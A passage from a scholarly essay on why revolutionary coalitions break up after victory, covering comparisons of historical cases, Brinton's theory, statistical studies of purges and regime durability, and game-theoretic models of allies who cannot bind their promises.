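| Russia, 1917–22 | Bolsheviks in the capital | None; written terms with the Left SRs came weeks later | Destroyed | Civil war | Expulsion, prison, some executions |
| Iran, 1979–83 | Split between guerrillas, local committees and a shaken army | None | Destroyed, though much of the army survived | Regional revolts, then war with Iraq | Bans, prison, exile, thousands of deaths |
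| China, 1927 | Nationalist army, with weaker workers' militias | Yes, limits on Communist posts | Warlords partly beaten, partly won over | The old war continued and a civil war began | Mass killing; survivors went underground |
| Mexico, 1914–15 | Several comparable armies | Partial, a promise to hold a convention | Army dissolved by treaty | Civil war among the victors | Military defeat; some later made peace |
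| Nicaragua, from 1979 | Sandinistas | Yes, a junta and a council | Destroyed | Contra war | Loss of power, censorship, some exile; election win in 1990 |
| Egypt, 2011–13 | The old regime's army | None | President gone, army and ministries intact | No civil war, but an insurgency in Sinai | Brotherhood killed, jailed and banned; then arrests of secular activists |
| Poland, 1989–90 | The old regime | Yes, between regime and opposition | Bargained with | None | Split into rival parties |
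| South Africa, 1990–96 | The old regime's army and police | Yes, guaranteed cabinet posts | Bargained with | No civil war; some local violence | Main alliance survived |
| Syria, since 2024 | HTS and its allies in Damascus; the SDF in the north-east | None | Destroyed | Local fighting, including with the SDF | Mostly absorbed; unfinished |

### Brinton's moderates and radicals

The best-known theory of how victorious coalitions break up comes from the American historian Crane Brinton. In *The Anatomy of Revolution* (1938) he compared the English Revolution of the 1640s with the American, French and Russian revolutions. He thought all but the American Revolution followed a similar course. After a short period of unity, the victors find they disagree, and moderates form the first government. Radicals build a rival centre of power, take over by force and rule through terror. Eventually the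 terror subsides and the country settles down under a strong ruler.

Brinton gave several reasons why the radicals win. They are better organised and more obedient to their leaders. The moderates have to run the worn-out institutions of the old state and take the blame for its failures. They also hesitate to fight their recent allies, and they make poor war leaders.

Russia follows Brinton's sequence closely, but he used Russia to build the theory, so it can't serve as a test. Iran is a better test because its revolution came four decades after the theory. Bazargan's moderate government gave way to a more determined faction with its own courts and militias. But Brinton described power as moving from right to left, and in Iran the clergy destroyed the Marxists as well as the liberals. Nicaragua fits for about a year. The moderates quit the junta and the armed left took over, but there was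 no reign of terror, and a moderate eventually won the presidency.

The other cases fit Brinton's pattern badly. In China the conservative wing of the alliance massacred the radicals. In Mexico Carranza had the most cautious programme of the three main leaders, and his side won the war. In Egypt the old regime's army ended the revolution. In Syria a faction with jihadist origins held power from the first day and has since become more moderate in public. South Africa had no radical takeover. Poland fits only if "radical" is stretched to cover Wałęsa, who promised faster change and beat Mazowiecki.

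Brinton's reasons hold up better than his sequence. The better-organised side usually won, whatever its politics. His point about hesitation also fits China with the roles reversed, because the Communists there avoided criticising their ally while he prepared to kill them. Brinton warned against expecting revolutions to be identical, so the fault lies mainly with later readers who treat his pattern as a law.

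### What goes with a purge, and what does not

The cases in the table differ most clearly in how the old regime ended. In Poland and South Africa, the revolutionaries bargained with it, and the winning coalition did not destroy its own members. In the other cases, the old regime collapsed, lost a war, or kept its army without making a firm bargain. Of these, only Syria might still avoid a purge or a war between the main partners.

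A bargain may prevent a purge partly because it leaves no single revolutionary faction in control of armed force. Wałęsa could not have arrested Mazowiecki in early 1990, even if he had wanted to, because he did not control the police. A bargain also gives people practice in keeping agreements with people they dislike, and it produces courts, election rules and timetables that a losing faction can use later. In South Africa these rules covered the ANC's rivals as well as the old government.

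But keeping armed force away from every partner seems to help only if whoever holds it stays out of their quarrels. In Egypt, too, the old regime's army controlled the weapons and no revolutionary faction did, yet the electoral winner ended up in prison. The generals had not accepted any settlement that they expected to live under, and one half of the coalition was willing to call them in against the other.

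Control of force explains more about who wins than about how harshly the winners treat the losers. The Nationalists in Shanghai and the Sandinistas in Managua both had far more firepower than their partners, but the Nationalists carried out a massacre, while the Sandinistas packed a council with their supporters. The Chinese Communists had armed followers and were recruiting quickly, whereas Nicaragua's moderates had a newspaper and some business associations. A partner with some weapons, but too few to win, may be in the most danger, because it frightens the stronger side without being able to stop it. The MEK in Iran and the Left SRs in Russia were in a similar position. In Mexico, where the armies were closer to equal, the partners fought a war.

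Some coalitions that ended in purges had written rules for sharing power, as did some that ended peacefully. In China and Nicaragua, the stronger partner broke or rewrote the rules once it could. Rules lasted longer in Poland and South Africa, where each side could still seriously harm the other for cheating.

Whether a coalition still has a common enemy is a weaker guide to its fate than it first appears. Solidarity split after its enemy faded, but Chiang attacked his allies while the warlords still held Beijing. Losing an enemy may start a quarrel, but it doesn't determine whether the quarrel ends in an election or a massacre. Civil war doesn't explain which coalitions ended in a purge either. Egypt had a purge without a civil war, and in China and Mexico the civil war resulted from the falling-out. Elections alone don't protect anyone, since Morsi's supporters were purged after he won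 one.

Policy differences don't closely match the outcomes either. The ANC was a broad nationalist movement and the Communist Party wanted socialism, but they had worked together for decades and shared many members. The factions that fought each other in Mexico disagreed about land, though probably less deeply than Mandela's ANC disagreed with the National Party, with which it shared a cabinet.

All of this rests on very little evidence. Leaving out Syria, there are eight finished cases, including Russia and Iran, and two of them ended without a purge or a war between partners. A trait assigned at random to two of the eight cases would have a 1 in 28 chance of matching those two. Someone comparing revolutions can easily think of ten unrelated traits of this kind, and testing all ten would give about a 30 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match.

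The conditions that lead to a bargain with the old regime might keep the winning coalition together even without one. Governments and oppositions tend to negotiate when neither can win outright and both have leaders who can make their followers accept a deal. Poland and South Africa also both reached their settlements around the end of the Cold War, when foreign governments strongly favoured elections.

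The cases are also not fully independent. The fall of the Communist governments in Eastern Europe, which began in Poland, helped persuade de Klerk that he could risk legalising the ANC. The Bolsheviks, who had removed their own partners a few years before, told the Chinese Communists to stay in an alliance with a party whose army could destroy them.

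## Statistical studies of purges and revolutionary regimes

Political scientists have assembled far more cases than the nine revolutions compared above, but mostly on related subjects. Some recorded which officials a dictator removed and when. Others recorded how long revolutionary governments lasted or how often the old regime came back. These data help explain why a winner might turn on its helpers, but they are much less useful for estimating how often one allied organisation turns on another.

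### Whom coup leaders purge

Goldring and Matthews studied rulers who took power in a regime-change coup, one that replaces the whole group at the top instead of only the leader. They identified 289 people who sat on 32 ruling bodies, such as juntas and politburos, between 1948 and 2000, and recorded how each one left. They counted a person as purged only if the ruler expelled them from the body and they lost every other powerful post. Rulers purged 31 of the 289, or 10.7 percent.

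The hypothesis was that a ruler weighs the harm of losing someone against the danger of keeping them. Generals and security chiefs protect him from popular uprisings and foreign enemies, so he should purge them less often than civilians. But anyone who played a leading part in the coup has already shown a willingness to overthrow a ruler. Such people also have the strongest claim to share power and often hold posts where they can promote their own followers, so the ruler has more to gain by removing them.

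Iraq's coup of July 1968 fits this reasoning. Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr became president, and two generals who had plotted with him took the defence and interior ministries. Within a few years he had removed both, and one was assassinated in Kuwait. Saddam Hussein had persuaded al-Bakr that this general was planning a coup. Saddam had played only a small part in the 1968 coup, so Goldring and Matthews do not count him as a key plotter, but he forced al-Bakr out in 1979.

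| | Leading part in the coup | Minor part or none |
|---|---|---|
| Military and security officials | 14 of 82 purged (17.1%) | 4 of 114 purged (3.5%) |
| Civilians | 1 of 9 purged (11.1%) | 12 of 84 purged (14.3%) |

Helping to lead the coup raised an officer's risk of being purged to roughly what most civilians already faced. A further analysis followed people year by year and adjusted for length of service, earlier purges, failed coups and differences between rulers. In that analysis, an officer who had been a key plotter had an estimated 6.4 percent chance of being purged in a given year, compared with 0.5 percent for other officers and 4.9 percent for civilians who had not been key plotters.

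The gap in purge rates between key plotters and other officers is probably real, but its size is uncertain because rulers purged only four of the other officers. Counting forced resignations as purges lowers the key plotters' overall rate from about five times that of other officers to about three times.

Goldring and Matthews predicted that civilian plotters would be in the most danger, but rulers purged only one of the nine. Five of the other eight were Czechoslovak Communists, who came to power in 1948 through a largely civilian coup and kept running the country through their party. Nine people are too few to show that civilian plotters are safe, but the idea that rulers purge their helpers is supported only for helpers from the armed forces and security services.

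The authors chose the ruling bodies by hand, for variety and the availability of good sources. They describe their findings as associations, and these changed little when each body was left out in turn. Since everyone in the data served under a ruler who took power in a coup, the comparison can't show whether such rulers purge more than others.

The data also leave out some people relevant to revolutionary coalitions. In Czechoslovakia, the Communists won a struggle against non-communist ministers in a coalition cabinet, which is close to a purge of partners. The dataset omits the defeated ministers because it covers only Communist Party leaders from that point on. It does include Babrak Karmal, who led one of the two wings of the Communist party that seized power in Afghanistan in 1978. After he lost a factional dispute, the government sent him to Prague as ambassador. The dataset counts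 him as demoted because he kept his seat on the party's central committee, though his followers may have seen his removal as more than a demotion.

### Why a ruler may strike when rivals are weak

*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) examines when rulers purge. A ruler whose generals can easily overthrow him has the most to gain from removing them, but he is also the least able to do it safely, because a purge can set off a coup. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was out of the country. Within 17 hours the army had occupied the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. This risk is a reason to doubt what many scholars had assumed, that rulers purge most when they fear a coup.

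Sudduth argues that rulers purge when their rivals are temporarily weak. Rivals who expect to recover may tolerate a limited purge and wait, because a coup attempted while they are weak would probably fail. The ruler acts then because he knows his advantage will not last.

A successful coup creates this kind of opportunity because it shows every officer that the new ruler has enough armed supporters to defeat a plot, and few want to join a plot that looks likely to fail. After a few years, officers can no longer assume that those supporters are still loyal.

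To test this, Sudduth used news reports and country histories on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. For each year, Sudduth recorded whether the leader dismissed or demoted potentially threatening officers, or the ministers in charge of the army and police. Leaders did this in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. The number falls to 303 when people removed for their ties to the previous government are left out, which is closer to a count of purges of the leader's own helpers.

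Rulers who had taken power in a coup were less likely than others to lose it in another coup during roughly their first three years. They were also more likely to purge, and that difference was statistically significant for about six years. Sudduth's estimates imply that their odds of purging were about three times those of other rulers in the first year (about 2.4 times on the narrower measure) and about 1.4 times by the sixth. Other rulers purged least at the start, when their risk of a coup was highest.

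Sudduth found that leaders who had purged more in the past were somewhat more likely to purge again, which is evidence against the idea that coup leaders purge less over time because they run out of people to remove. The early advantage these rulers had in avoiding coups remained when purges were added to the statistical model of coup risk. This counts against the possibility that early purges kept them safe, though such a control can't fully settle which came first.

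Sudduth also compared each ruler's estimated risk of a coup with the typical risk in that country. When the risk was one percentage point lower, the odds of a purge were about 8 to 11 percent higher. This is weaker support than it looks, because the risk estimates depend partly on how and how long ago the ruler came to power, which the earlier result also relied on.

The idea of striking partners when they are weak fits revolutions better than the timetable does. Chiang Kai-shek attacked the Shanghai militias before they could turn a few captured weapons into a lasting army. In Iran, however, the clergy's partners were weaker in 1981 than in 1979, and most of the killing came more than two years after the victory. Sudduth's theory also implies that a group whose strength is about to fall should fight at once. That may describe the MEK's decision to revolt in June 1981.

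### Revolutions and regimes that last

The largest body of statistical work on revolutionary governments is about how long they survive. In *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (2020), Lachapelle, Levitsky, Way and colleagues analysed all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 and argued that those that began in violent social revolution are especially durable. Levitsky and Way develop the argument and report more of the results in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*.

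They define a social revolution as a violent overthrow from below in which the old state collapses and the winners quickly try to remake society. They find only 20 regimes since 1900 that came from such revolutions. Eighteen come from a list of 355 autocracies. The other two, in Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919, fell within months and were found in a separate search of leaders who held power for less than a year. The 20 include Russia, Iran, Mexico and Nicaragua. They exclude Egypt in 2011 and South Africa in 1994 because most of the old state survived, and Nationalist China because Chiang's government did not try to transform society.

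An estimated 71 percent of revolutionary regimes lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19 percent of other autocracies. In any given year, a revolutionary regime was about a fifth as likely to break down. The difference remained after adjusting for wealth, growth, oil and type of regime. Ruling parties don't fully explain it, since revolutionary regimes were also less than half as likely to collapse in a given year as other party-run autocracies.

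The 71 percent figure appears to leave out Finland and Hungary. Recalculating survival from the published list of regimes, with the data ending in 2015, gives 71 percent without those two and about 64 percent with them. The gap is still very large, but it is based on only a few regimes.

Levitsky and Way argue that outside threats harden revolutionary regimes. The new government is usually weak when it takes power, and it provokes opponents by seizing property, attacking religious or social customs, or trying to spread the revolution abroad. These opponents respond with rebellion or invasion, often with foreign help. Seventeen of the 20 revolutions led to a civil or external war.

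Some governments lose these wars. Those that survive have leaders who are afraid to split, because leaving looks like treason while enemies threaten the country. These governments also have a large army and police force, commanded by veterans of the revolution, that rarely turn on them. The military overthrew only two of the 20 regimes, in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau.

Finally, Levitsky and Way argue that war gives a revolutionary government both the means and an excuse to destroy rival parties, along with landowners, churches, old armies and anyone else who could organise opposition. They cite the Bolsheviks' removal of the Mensheviks and SRs as an example. But in both Russia and Iran the first removals came before the main war, so war may explain why the winners finished removing their rivals, but not why they started.

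Levitsky and Way think internal purges are less common than the saying that revolutions devour their children suggests. They find none in Cuba, Mozambique, Nicaragua or Vietnam. They also read the purges by Stalin and Mao as signs of cohesion, because so few leaders broke away even when in danger. But they measure cohesion by how rarely senior officials defect, so a government whose leaders trust one another can score the same as one whose leaders are terrified.

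### Whether removing rivals makes a regime last

Levitsky and Way argue that the same wars tend to produce a united leadership, a loyal army and the destruction of rivals. When these occur together, researchers cannot tell from survival rates how much each contributed. A loyal army, for example, might both keep a regime in power and lead it to destroy its rivals. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the winning faction in a revolution is wise to destroy its partners.

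Another difficulty is that a regime's long survival may partly cause the destruction of its rivals, since a government that lasts for decades has more opportunity to wipe them out than one that falls after five months. China, Vietnam and Yugoslavia are more useful cases because the communists there defeated many of their rivals during the struggle for power, before their long rule began. Even so, those defeats may have been a sign of the strength that later kept the communists in office.

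The leaders' beliefs could also produce both the purges and the durability. Levitsky and Way think strongly ideological leaders take risks that more practical politicians would avoid, and so provoke the wars that harden their regimes. Such leaders may also be less willing to share power with people who disagree with them. They would then purge their partners and build durable governments even if the purges did not help the governments last.

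Individual regimes point in different directions:

- Nicaragua's Sandinistas left the Catholic Church able to organise against them, and lost power in the 1990 election.
- Bolivia's revolutionary government left strong trade unions in place and lasted twelve years, but it was the army that overthrew it.
- Algeria's rulers left the mosque networks standing and later faced mass protest and a civil war, but the regime survived.
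- Cambodia's Khmer Rouge destroyed almost every independent institution in the country and fell to a Vietnamese invasion within four years.

Destroying rivals was therefore neither necessary for survival nor enough to ensure it. It probably protects a government against mass protest, since people who have no union, church or party find it hard to keep a protest going. It helps much less against a foreign army. Because former allies are only some of the rivals in this research, it can't show whether removing them protects a regime more than removing landowners or tribal chiefs does.

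### How often the old regime returns

A faction that keeps its partners might fear that their quarrels will let the old regime back in. Clarke collected data on how often old regimes return after a revolution. The data cover 123 revolutions since 1900, armed and unarmed, using a broader definition that counts any case where mass mobilisation brought down a regime.

To count as a counterrevolution, an attempt had to include people who had held office in the old regime, use irregular means such as a coup or invasion rather than an election, and take place within ten years. Clarke found 98 attempts across 65 of the revolutions. Twenty-two succeeded, so the old regime returned after 18 percent of all the revolutions studied.

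Attempts were about as common after violent revolutions as after peaceful ones, but Clarke estimates that nearly half succeeded after revolutions with very few deaths, compared with about 10 percent after the bloodiest. The table gives the estimated differences, in percentage points, between revolutions with and without each feature.

| Feature of the revolution | Chance of an attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that the old regime returns |
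|---|---|---|---|
| Involved a civil war | 6 lower | 23 lower | 16 lower |
| New government had its own armed force | 1 lower | 26 lower | 22 lower |

The differences in the probability of an attempt are small enough to be due to chance. A simple count shows a similar pattern. Old regimes overturned 5 of the 63 revolutionary governments that had their own armed force, and 17 of the 60 that did not. Clarke concludes that a return is "virtually impossible" once revolutionaries have won by violence. That is too strong, because five of the 22 overturned governments had their own armed force. Foreign armies played a large part in some of these defeats, as in Afghanistan in 2001.

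Clarke explains the pattern by who controls the armed forces. Revolutionaries who win power by fighting build their own army. Unarmed revolutions usually win because the old army stops defending the ruler, which leaves that army intact. They also tend to have broad coalitions, and when the partners fall out, the old regime's generals have a chance to retake power.

Cuba had one revolution of each kind. In 1933 strikes and protests brought down President Gerardo Machado, and the coalition split almost immediately. Students and junior officers installed a radical government, and moderate revolutionaries rebelled against it in November. The government had no troops of its own, so it had to ask the army, under Fulgencio Batista, to put down the rebellion. Batista meanwhile courted the moderates and the United States, and in January 1934 he forced the government out after about a hundred days.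 The rebels who overthrew Batista in 1959 had their own army, which defeated at least three attempts to remove them, including the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs.

This is good evidence that an armed force helps a revolutionary government survive. The evidence on quarrels between partners is weaker. Clarke's statistical models include no measure of how divided a coalition was, so that part of the argument relies on the case histories.

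Countries where revolutionaries take up arms may also differ in other ways. Clarke thinks these hidden differences are unlikely to explain the result, because they would mostly affect whether the old regime tries to return, and violence made little difference to that. But if the old regime's army was weak, for example, that could make it easier for rebels to win by force and also harder for the old regime to win later. Clarke's models adjust for several such differences, but with only 22 successful returns, they can separate the effects of only a limited number.

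An armed faction seems both useful and dangerous to a revolutionary coalition, since it protects all the members against the old regime but can also attack its partners. Clarke's data record only the protection. A government counts as a survivor whether its factions share power for ten years or one faction kills all the others. Russia is listed among the revolutions that the old regime failed to reverse, even though the Bolsheviks suppressed their coalition partners, the Left SRs.

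### No rate for purges of partners

None of these studies gives the share of revolutionary coalitions in which one faction purged the others, but three of their figures could easily be mistaken for it. Coup leaders purged 10.7 percent of the people on their ruling bodies, dictators purged officers in 10 percent of leader-years, and old regimes returned after 18 percent of revolutions. The first two figures concern purges of individuals, most of whom had no organisation of their own, and the third concerns the return of the enemy that the partners had defeated together. Under Sudduth's definition, even the ban on Iran's Tudeh party would not count as a purge unless the government also removed officers or security officials.

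Levitsky and Way's list comes a little closer, because all 20 of their revolutions led to authoritarian rule, so at least one partner in each could not compete freely for power. But they drew most of the list from a set of autocracies, which excluded any revolution that produced a democracy. They also believe social revolutions require too much force to lead directly to democracy. They may be right, but their list can't be used to test this.

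A proper count could start from Clarke's 123 revolutions. Researchers would list every faction that had its own organisation on the day of victory, then record what had happened to each after, say, two, five and ten years. The choice of dates would matter, since Nicaragua looks like a purge after seven years and much less like one after eleven. It would also matter whether researchers counted revolutions or partners. Iran adds one purge to a count of revolutions but could add as many as seven to a count of partners, so a few revolutions like it could make purges look far more common than they are.

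## Formal models of allies who cannot bind themselves

Economists have used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people will choose, to study why factions join a coalition that may turn on them and why some partners stay at peace after they win. Counting purges cannot answer these questions. Economists imagine a few players, give each one a strength, set rules for fighting, and work out what players who think ahead would do. The conclusions follow strictly from the rules, so their usefulness depends on how realistic the rules are.

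### Why three partners can be safer than two

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) presents an influential model of allies who cannot bind themselves. The final version was published in 2008. Every player has a known amount of power. Any group with more than half of the power present can remove everyone else, and it always succeeds. The survivors then play again under the same rule. Removals stop when no remaining group is both able and willing to carry out another. The survivors then divide the spoils in proportion to their power, and the players who were removed get nothing.

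Factions cannot bind themselves to promises about the next round, so a faction offered an alliance works out what its ally will want to do after they win.

Suppose, for illustration, that a regime with a power of 10 faces three factions with powers of 5, 4 and 3. Under the model's rules, no two factions can beat the regime, but all three together have 12 of the total power of 22, which is just enough.

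Before joining a revolutionary coalition, each faction has to consider whether its partners would remove it after the victory. Suppose the regime is gone and three factions remain, with strengths of 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so a group needs more than 6 to remove the rest. No faction has that much alone, but any two do. If the factions of 5 and 4 removed the faction of 3, however, the faction of 5 would hold more than half of what remained and would remove its last partner. In any unequal pair, the stronger member would do the same. The weaker member of each possible pair expects this and refuses to join, so all three factions share power in a self-enforcing coalition.

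The regime cannot save itself by offering a deal to one or two of the factions. Even the two largest have a combined power of only 9 against the regime's 10, so the regime would hold more than half of the power in any such alliance, and its partners would expect it to remove them next.

Small changes can reverse these results. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) adds a fifth player with a power of 20 to the same four. The four weaker players together have 22 out of 42 and could remove the strongest. But the player with 10 refuses because the other three would then turn on it, so all five stay at peace. Egorov and Sonin compare this to the Soviet leadership under Stalin. After his death in 1953, Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin removed Beria, who had run the secret police. According to the model, those three should then have shared power safely, but by the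 end of 1958 Khrushchev had pushed the other two out of the top leadership.

The number of partners also affects whether a coalition is stable. If all players are about equally strong, a group of three is stable but a group of four is not, because any three members can drop the fourth and then hold together. The next stable sizes are seven and fifteen. Acemoglu and colleagues expect three-person juntas to be more common than two-person ones for similar reasons. These numbers are probably too exact for real politics, but they show that a new partner can make a coalition unsafe even if everyone's aims stay the same.

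In the model in *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025), a regime is safest when its opponents have an obvious leader whom the others fear. The paper gives the example of a ruling group whose members have powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three weaker members hold 21 of the 41 and could remove the strongest, but the two smallest refuse because the member with 11 would then outweigh the two of them combined.

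### When one faction captures an army

A victorious coalition must also divide the old regime's power. In Egorov and Sonin's version of the model, the survivors receive it in proportion to the power they already have. Factions with power of 5, 4 and 3 would therefore keep the same ratios and still be safe from one another.

Factions do not divide barracks and arsenals so neatly. Suppose the strongest faction captures an army worth 3 and the rest of the regime's power disappears. That faction now has 8 out of 15, more than half, and can remove both partners without help from either. Capturing anything above 2 would have been enough. The faction of 4 would need to capture more than 4 to dominate in the same way, and the faction of 3 more than 6. The danger therefore depends on both who takes the army and how strong it is.

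In this model, if everyone could foresee the capture, the two weaker factions would refuse to help overthrow the regime, because nobody joins a fight knowing that their own side will remove them later. A purge of revolutionary partners therefore requires an event they did not expect, such as a capture.

Real factions may join anyway if the old regime treats them badly enough. The models don't cover this case because their players receive a share of the spoils as long as peace lasts, whereas the Shah's outlawed opponents received none.

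### Fights that the stronger side can lose

Polborn and Polborn also assume that promises about the next round are not binding, but in their model the larger side can lose. A side of strength a beats a side of strength d with probability a^α/(a^α + d^α), where α (alpha) sets how much extra strength helps. A side twice as strong as its opponent wins two times in three when α is 1, four times in five when α is 2, and about 97 percent of the time when α is 5. When α is very high, the larger side almost always wins, as in the earlier model.

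Another calculation from the model uses three players with powers of 0.29, 0.31 and 0.40, chosen for illustration, and sets α to 2. If nobody fights, each player gets a share of the spoils equal to its power. If the two weaker players attack the strongest, their combined power is 0.60, and they win with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69.

If the two weaker players beat the strongest, they then fight each other, and the weakest wins that fight with probability 0.47. Its chance of winning both fights is about 0.32, more than its peaceful share of 0.29. The middle player's expected payoff rises from 0.31 to 0.37, while the strongest player's falls from 0.40 to 0.31.

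The weakest player gains on average even though it loses everything about two times in three. It knows its ally will turn on it, but it joins because it has a nearly even chance in that second fight. In the earlier model it would refuse, because the slightly stronger ally would be certain to win. With these strengths, the attack stays worthwhile for the weakest player until α reaches about 13.

Pairs are almost always unstable in this model too. When α is above 1, the stronger player's chance of winning a fight is greater than its share of the spoils in peace, so it attacks. When α is below 1, the weaker player attacks. They are indifferent only when α is exactly 1. So once a fight among three players begins, it continues until only one is left.

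### Starting a fight to force a partner's hand

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, allies have to agree before they attack. Polborn and Polborn also let one player start a fight alone, and the third player can then join either side or stay out. This change matters as much as the uncertain outcomes do.

The three factions with powers of 3, 4 and 5 show why. They were safe from one another in the earlier model but are not in this one. The table gives each faction's chance of ending up with everything, or its share of the spoils if nobody fights.

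| What happens | Faction of 3 | Faction of 4 | Faction of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| α = 2: the two strongest agree to attack the weakest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| α = 5: the middle faction attacks the strongest, and the weakest joins it | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| α = 5: the middle faction attacks the strongest, and the weakest stands aside | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

When α is 2, the two strongest factions both expect to gain by removing the weakest. When α is 5, no two factions would agree in advance to attack the third. But if the middle faction attacks the strongest anyway, the weakest can no longer choose peace, because the winner will attack it next. It would rather face the middle faction than the strongest in that last fight, so it joins an attack it would have rejected beforehand. The middle faction doubles its chances by attacking first and counting on the weakest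 to join.

Polborn and Polborn prove that the middle player will do this whenever all three players differ in strength, none has half the power, and α is high enough. So even when battles are almost perfectly predictable, three partners are safe only if nobody can start a fight without an ally's consent. In a revolution, a single commander can often start one without that consent.

Their example is Stalin's rise after Lenin died in 1924. Seven men sat on the Politburo, the party's top committee. Stalin first allied with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, whom many saw as Lenin's heir. In 1925 and 1926 he turned on Zinoviev and Kamenev with the help of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, while Trotsky took neither side. Trotsky lost his position next and was expelled from the Soviet Union in 1929. Stalin then removed Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky from the Politburo in 1929 and 1930. By the end of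 1940, Tomsky had killed himself before the police could arrest him, and Stalin had ordered the killing of the other five.

This was an internal purge, but the alliances kept changing, as they do in a fight between factions. Few people in 1924 would have called Stalin the most powerful of the seven. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, Zinoviev and Kamenev could have helped him only if they had misjudged what he would do next. In the newer model, they might have taken a reasonable gamble and lost.

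The model still fits Stalin's rise only loosely. His case helped motivate the model, so it cannot also test it. The model also has only three players, whose relative strengths stay the same after a victory. Stalin gained posts and followers each time he removed a rival, which may explain more of his success than the order of his alliances does. Polborn and Polborn leave power captured from defeated rivals for future research.

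### When three players stay at peace

In the model, peace is possible only if fighting gives the stronger side a modest advantage and no player has more than half of the power. Peace is most likely when the two weaker players together are barely stronger than the strongest, because they have little to gain by attacking it. Three nearly equal players are not safe, since any two can improve their chances by attacking the third.

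Peace holds, for example, when the three players have powers of 0.22, 0.29 and 0.49 and α is 1.2. No two players would both gain by attacking the third, and the strongest would lower its expected payoff from 0.49 to 0.47 by fighting the others one at a time. The margins are small because, at this value of α, a player's chance of winning is close to its peaceful share.

Polborn and Polborn also classify powers of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 as peaceful when α is 2.2, but this appears to be a mistake. Under their rules, the strongest player could attack the middle one, and the weakest would do better to stand aside. The attacker's expected payoff would then rise from 0.50 to 0.60. Peace may therefore be even rarer in the model than they report.

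Real governments look more peaceful than these models predict. Egorov and Sonin cite research by Newson and Trebbi on elites in sub-Saharan Africa and China, which found that factions often balance one another and that one faction does not usually take everything. Egorov and Sonin also cite research which found that African ruling coalitions were fairly large and included ethnic groups in proportion to their size. These are mostly established governments, so the findings can't show what happens in the first months after a revolution. But they suggest that the models leave out something that helps partners coexist.

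### How much depends on the assumptions

Indifference to risk is probably the least realistic assumption. In the example with powers of 0.29, 0.31 and 0.40, the weakest player gives up a guaranteed 29 percent of the spoils for a 32 percent chance of having them all. Many people would refuse that trade. In the model, losing is also no worse than having no share. If losing meant prison or execution, and the weakest player counted that as an additional loss equal to just 5 percent of the total spoils, attacking would no longer be worthwhile. Factions that expect only exclusion if they lose should be more willing to gamble than factions that expect prison or execution.

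The basic model also assumes that fighting destroys none of the prize, and this assumption matters most for pairs. After the two weaker players win, the stronger of them has a peaceful share of 51.7 percent and a 53.3 percent chance of winning a second fight. That difference is hardly enough reason to start a civil war. If each fight destroyed a little over 3 percent of the prize, the stronger player would do better to keep the peace.

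But Polborn and Polborn point out that a weak player will join an alliance more readily if it expects its ally to leave it alone afterwards. In the same example, if each fight destroyed between about 3 and 13 percent of the prize, the two weaker players would still gain by attacking the strongest but would then have no reason to fight each other. Destructive wars can therefore protect the winning partners from each other while encouraging them to attack someone else.

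Both models also assume that everyone knows how strong everyone else is. Peace among three players largely depends on this, because the weaker member of a possible pair has to know that it is weaker. If the factions of 4 and 3 each believed it was the stronger of the two, they would join forces to remove the faction of 5. Such mistakes are likely in a revolution, because a faction that was illegal a few months earlier has rarely had a chance to count its supporters.

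The players in these models never split, but real factions do. Suppose the faction of 4 breaks into groups of 2.5 and 1.5. Together with the faction of 3, these groups hold 7 of the 12 units of power. Under the rules of Acemoglu and colleagues, the three can remove the faction of 5, which was secure before the split, and then share power safely.

Measuring power with a single number is also hard to defend. A faction might have a following in the villages or soldiers near the capital, and one can't easily replace the other. Partners who need different things from each other have a reason to stay together that doesn't show up in a comparison of their total strength.

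### Making a promise worth believing

Neither model includes a court or police force with authority over the players. Several related models include other ways for allies to make their promises more believable.

Polborn and Polborn rule out payments between partners to keep the peace. When only the factions of 5 and 4 remain and α is 2, the stronger would get 56 percent of the spoils in peace and has a 61 percent chance of winning a fight. The weaker could remove the incentive to attack by handing over about 5 percent of the spoils, but the stronger could accept the payment and attack anyway.

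*The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger, 2024) extends a model in which a leader buys the loyalty of a small inner circle while a challenger tries to lure its members away. The challenger can offer a large reward on the day of the coup but can't promise to keep paying, because once in power the challenger may choose different supporters. In one of Zeilberger's examples, a ruler needs 300 supporters from a pool of 10,000, so a defector has a 3 percent chance of keeping a place after the coup.

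This gives the current leader an advantage, but only if the inner circle feels secure. If its members expect to be no safer under him than under the challenger, he has to match the challenger's best offer, which in Zeilberger's example leaves him nothing to spend as he likes. A ruler with a reputation for purging his helpers may therefore have to pay the remaining ones more. Zeilberger notes that members of the inner circle could have a reason to permit purges, since their insecurity raises what the ruler must pay for their support.

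Supporters can also make their loyalty conditional. Myerson (2008), in *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, starts with a new leader whose supporters have difficulty trusting him. According to Egorov and Sonin's summary, the leader solves this problem by accepting limits on his power, and his supporters back him only while he respects them. The limits work because breaking them would lose him supporters he needs.

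Supporters can protect one another from a leader only if they find out when he cheats one of them. Egorov and Sonin describe a model by Gehlbach and Keefer in which members of a ruling party learn when its leaders seize another member's property, and so have a reason to protect one another. Outsiders lose their property without other outsiders hearing of it. But in Iran the partners usually knew when the government attacked one of them, and several were pleased, so knowing about a broken promise is not enough to make partners protect one another.

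A strong faction could also reassure its partners by becoming weaker. *Elite Persistence, Power Struggles, and Coalition Dynamics* (Fan, 2023) extends a model of repeated alliances and removals by letting players give up power. Giving up power can help a group commit to a smaller ruling circle and help weak players survive, but it also concentrates power in fewer hands.

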